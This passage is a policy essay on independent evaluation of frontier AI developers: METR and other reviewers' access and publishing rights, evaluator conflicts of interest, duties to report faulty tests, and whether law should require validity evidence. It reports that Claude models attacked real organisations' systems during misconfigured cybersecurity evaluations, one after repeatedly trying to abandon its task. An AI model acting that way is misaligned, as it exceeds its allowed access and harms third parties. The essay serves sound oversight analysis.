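Outside review could supply some of the evidence that a regulator lacks, if reviewers have enough access and can publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out the terms of one such review for METR. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It requested no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments without altering their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from the reported results but not whether the tests ran as described.

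A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose 30 of every 100 reviews find a serious fault, and developers block half of those. The public sees 85 reviews, of which 15 are critical, or 18% instead of 30%. A statement that the developer did not use its veto helps readers judge the review it appears in, but it can appear only in reviews the developer allowed.

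The terms have since improved for some evaluators. For its November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. For an earlier review, METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Such an assessment at least gives readers who cannot see the evidence an independent opinion on whether the developer had good reason to withhold it.

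Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees use company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings on risk.

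Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three levels of access, and those at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. The link between evaluation scores and harm is hardest to establish in biology, so SecureBio has the least freedom to publish on one of the hardest validity questions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publishing rights after the review.

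OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they will not directly check claims about dangerous capabilities.

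All these evaluators have a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should be independent of the company it reviews and own no equity in it. But Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Even an evaluator without a financial stake may feel pressure to please the developer, because it needs access to the next model and the developer can invite someone else. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning evaluators itself, or by guaranteeing an evaluator access for several releases regardless of its findings.

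### Who must report a faulty test

Deeper access has already exposed one fault that a developer had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic identified transcripts that the scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

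The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* identifies it as Irregular. According to SC Media, the model in the January case accidentally disabled its target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to abandon the task before attacking an outside machine. If the grader recorded a failure, that result was not evidence that the model lacked the capability being tested. In other runs, internet access could have raised a score by letting a model look up the answer. Because scores could be too low in some runs and too high in others, someone using the results later cannot simply adjust the total.

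Anthropic has notified all affected parties, apparently meaning the organisations that its models attacked. People who relied on scores from the faulty environments were affected too. Opus 4.6 came out in February, about six months before anyone at Anthropic noticed the January incident. If scores from these environments informed that model's assessment, its readers could not have known that the test conditions were wrong.

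The parties share the duty to tell these score users, but each can reach different people. Only Irregular, the test maker, knows everyone who has used its environments, so it would have to warn any other customer that received the same set-up. Anthropic ran the models and held the transcripts, so it should tell everyone it gave the scores to, including outside reviewers, regulators and the readers of its published reports. A reviewer who has repeated an affected score should correct their own report. Whoever discovers the fault first has to tell the others, and the contract between a developer and a test maker could require this within a few days.

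A useful notice would identify the affected versions and dates, list the published scores that depend on those versions, and give the results of a rerun. Until the rerun is done, anyone using an affected score should treat it as missing, particularly if it supports a rule-out claim.

The description of the fault also affects how people respond to it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a critic who complains about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and the critic says that Anthropic later walked this back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Someone who had heard only about the misconfiguration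 would repair the environment and miss the evidence about the models' propensities.

METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations and reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR was right to call this result initial, because Anthropic's first scan had missed a whole set of transcripts.

### Whether the law should require validity evidence

Much of this still depends on what developers agree to. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. California's SB 53 is binding, but Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A company could therefore comply by writing a weak test into its framework and following it. Illinois will require audits from 2028. How much this adds will depend on whether auditors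 check only that developers followed their procedures, or also whether their tests support their conclusions.

The case for a legal duty to provide validity evidence rests on developers' incentives. Developers usually gain from low scores, and those that run expensive trials compete with others that do not.

Such a duty could slow urgent decisions if it applied equally to every decision. A regulator facing a dangerous model cannot wait a year or more for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues'. But the duty could depend on how the score would be used. A regulator could temporarily restrict a model on weak evidence, then need better evidence to extend the restriction, while a developer would need good evidence before relaxing safeguards. Some temporary restrictions would fall on harmless models, and restricting a cyber model also takes a useful tool from people who repair software. A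 short time limit would reduce these harms but not remove them.

The more serious objection is that the methods are too immature to put into law. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She fears that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and wants the evidence itself to be public. Her argument concerns loss of control, but it also applies to biology, where no test yet meets the criteria for a common floor.

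Cotra gives a good reason not to write a particular benchmark or pass mark into law. A statute that named today's 32-step network attack would soon be out of date, and developers would have a reason to prepare models for that test. The same argument is weaker against a law requiring developers to explain what they infer from a score. Such a law could oblige a developer to state its claim, list the assumptions between score and claim, and give the evidence for each assumption or say it has none. Better methods could then replace old ones without a change in the law. Some evidence would have to remain confidential because it could help an attacker, but an independent reviewer would need to see it.

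Such a duty might also reward companies for paperwork rather than for good tests. A large company can produce a long validity argument for a poor test, and a regulator with few specialists may judge the argument by its length. A reporting standard such as STREAM makes omissions easier to spot, but the best protection is for an auditor to rerun some of the tests. If 4 of a developer's 40 tests are faulty, 5 tests chosen at random have about a 43% chance of including at least one faulty test, and 10 have about a 70% chance. The auditor should choose the tests after the developer submits its report, so that the developer cannot prepare only those.

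Rerunning an evaluation can reveal a broken grader or poor elicitation, but a written test can be repeatable and still leave out most of what a novice needs. The law would therefore also have to let independent specialists challenge the threat model and the choice of tasks.
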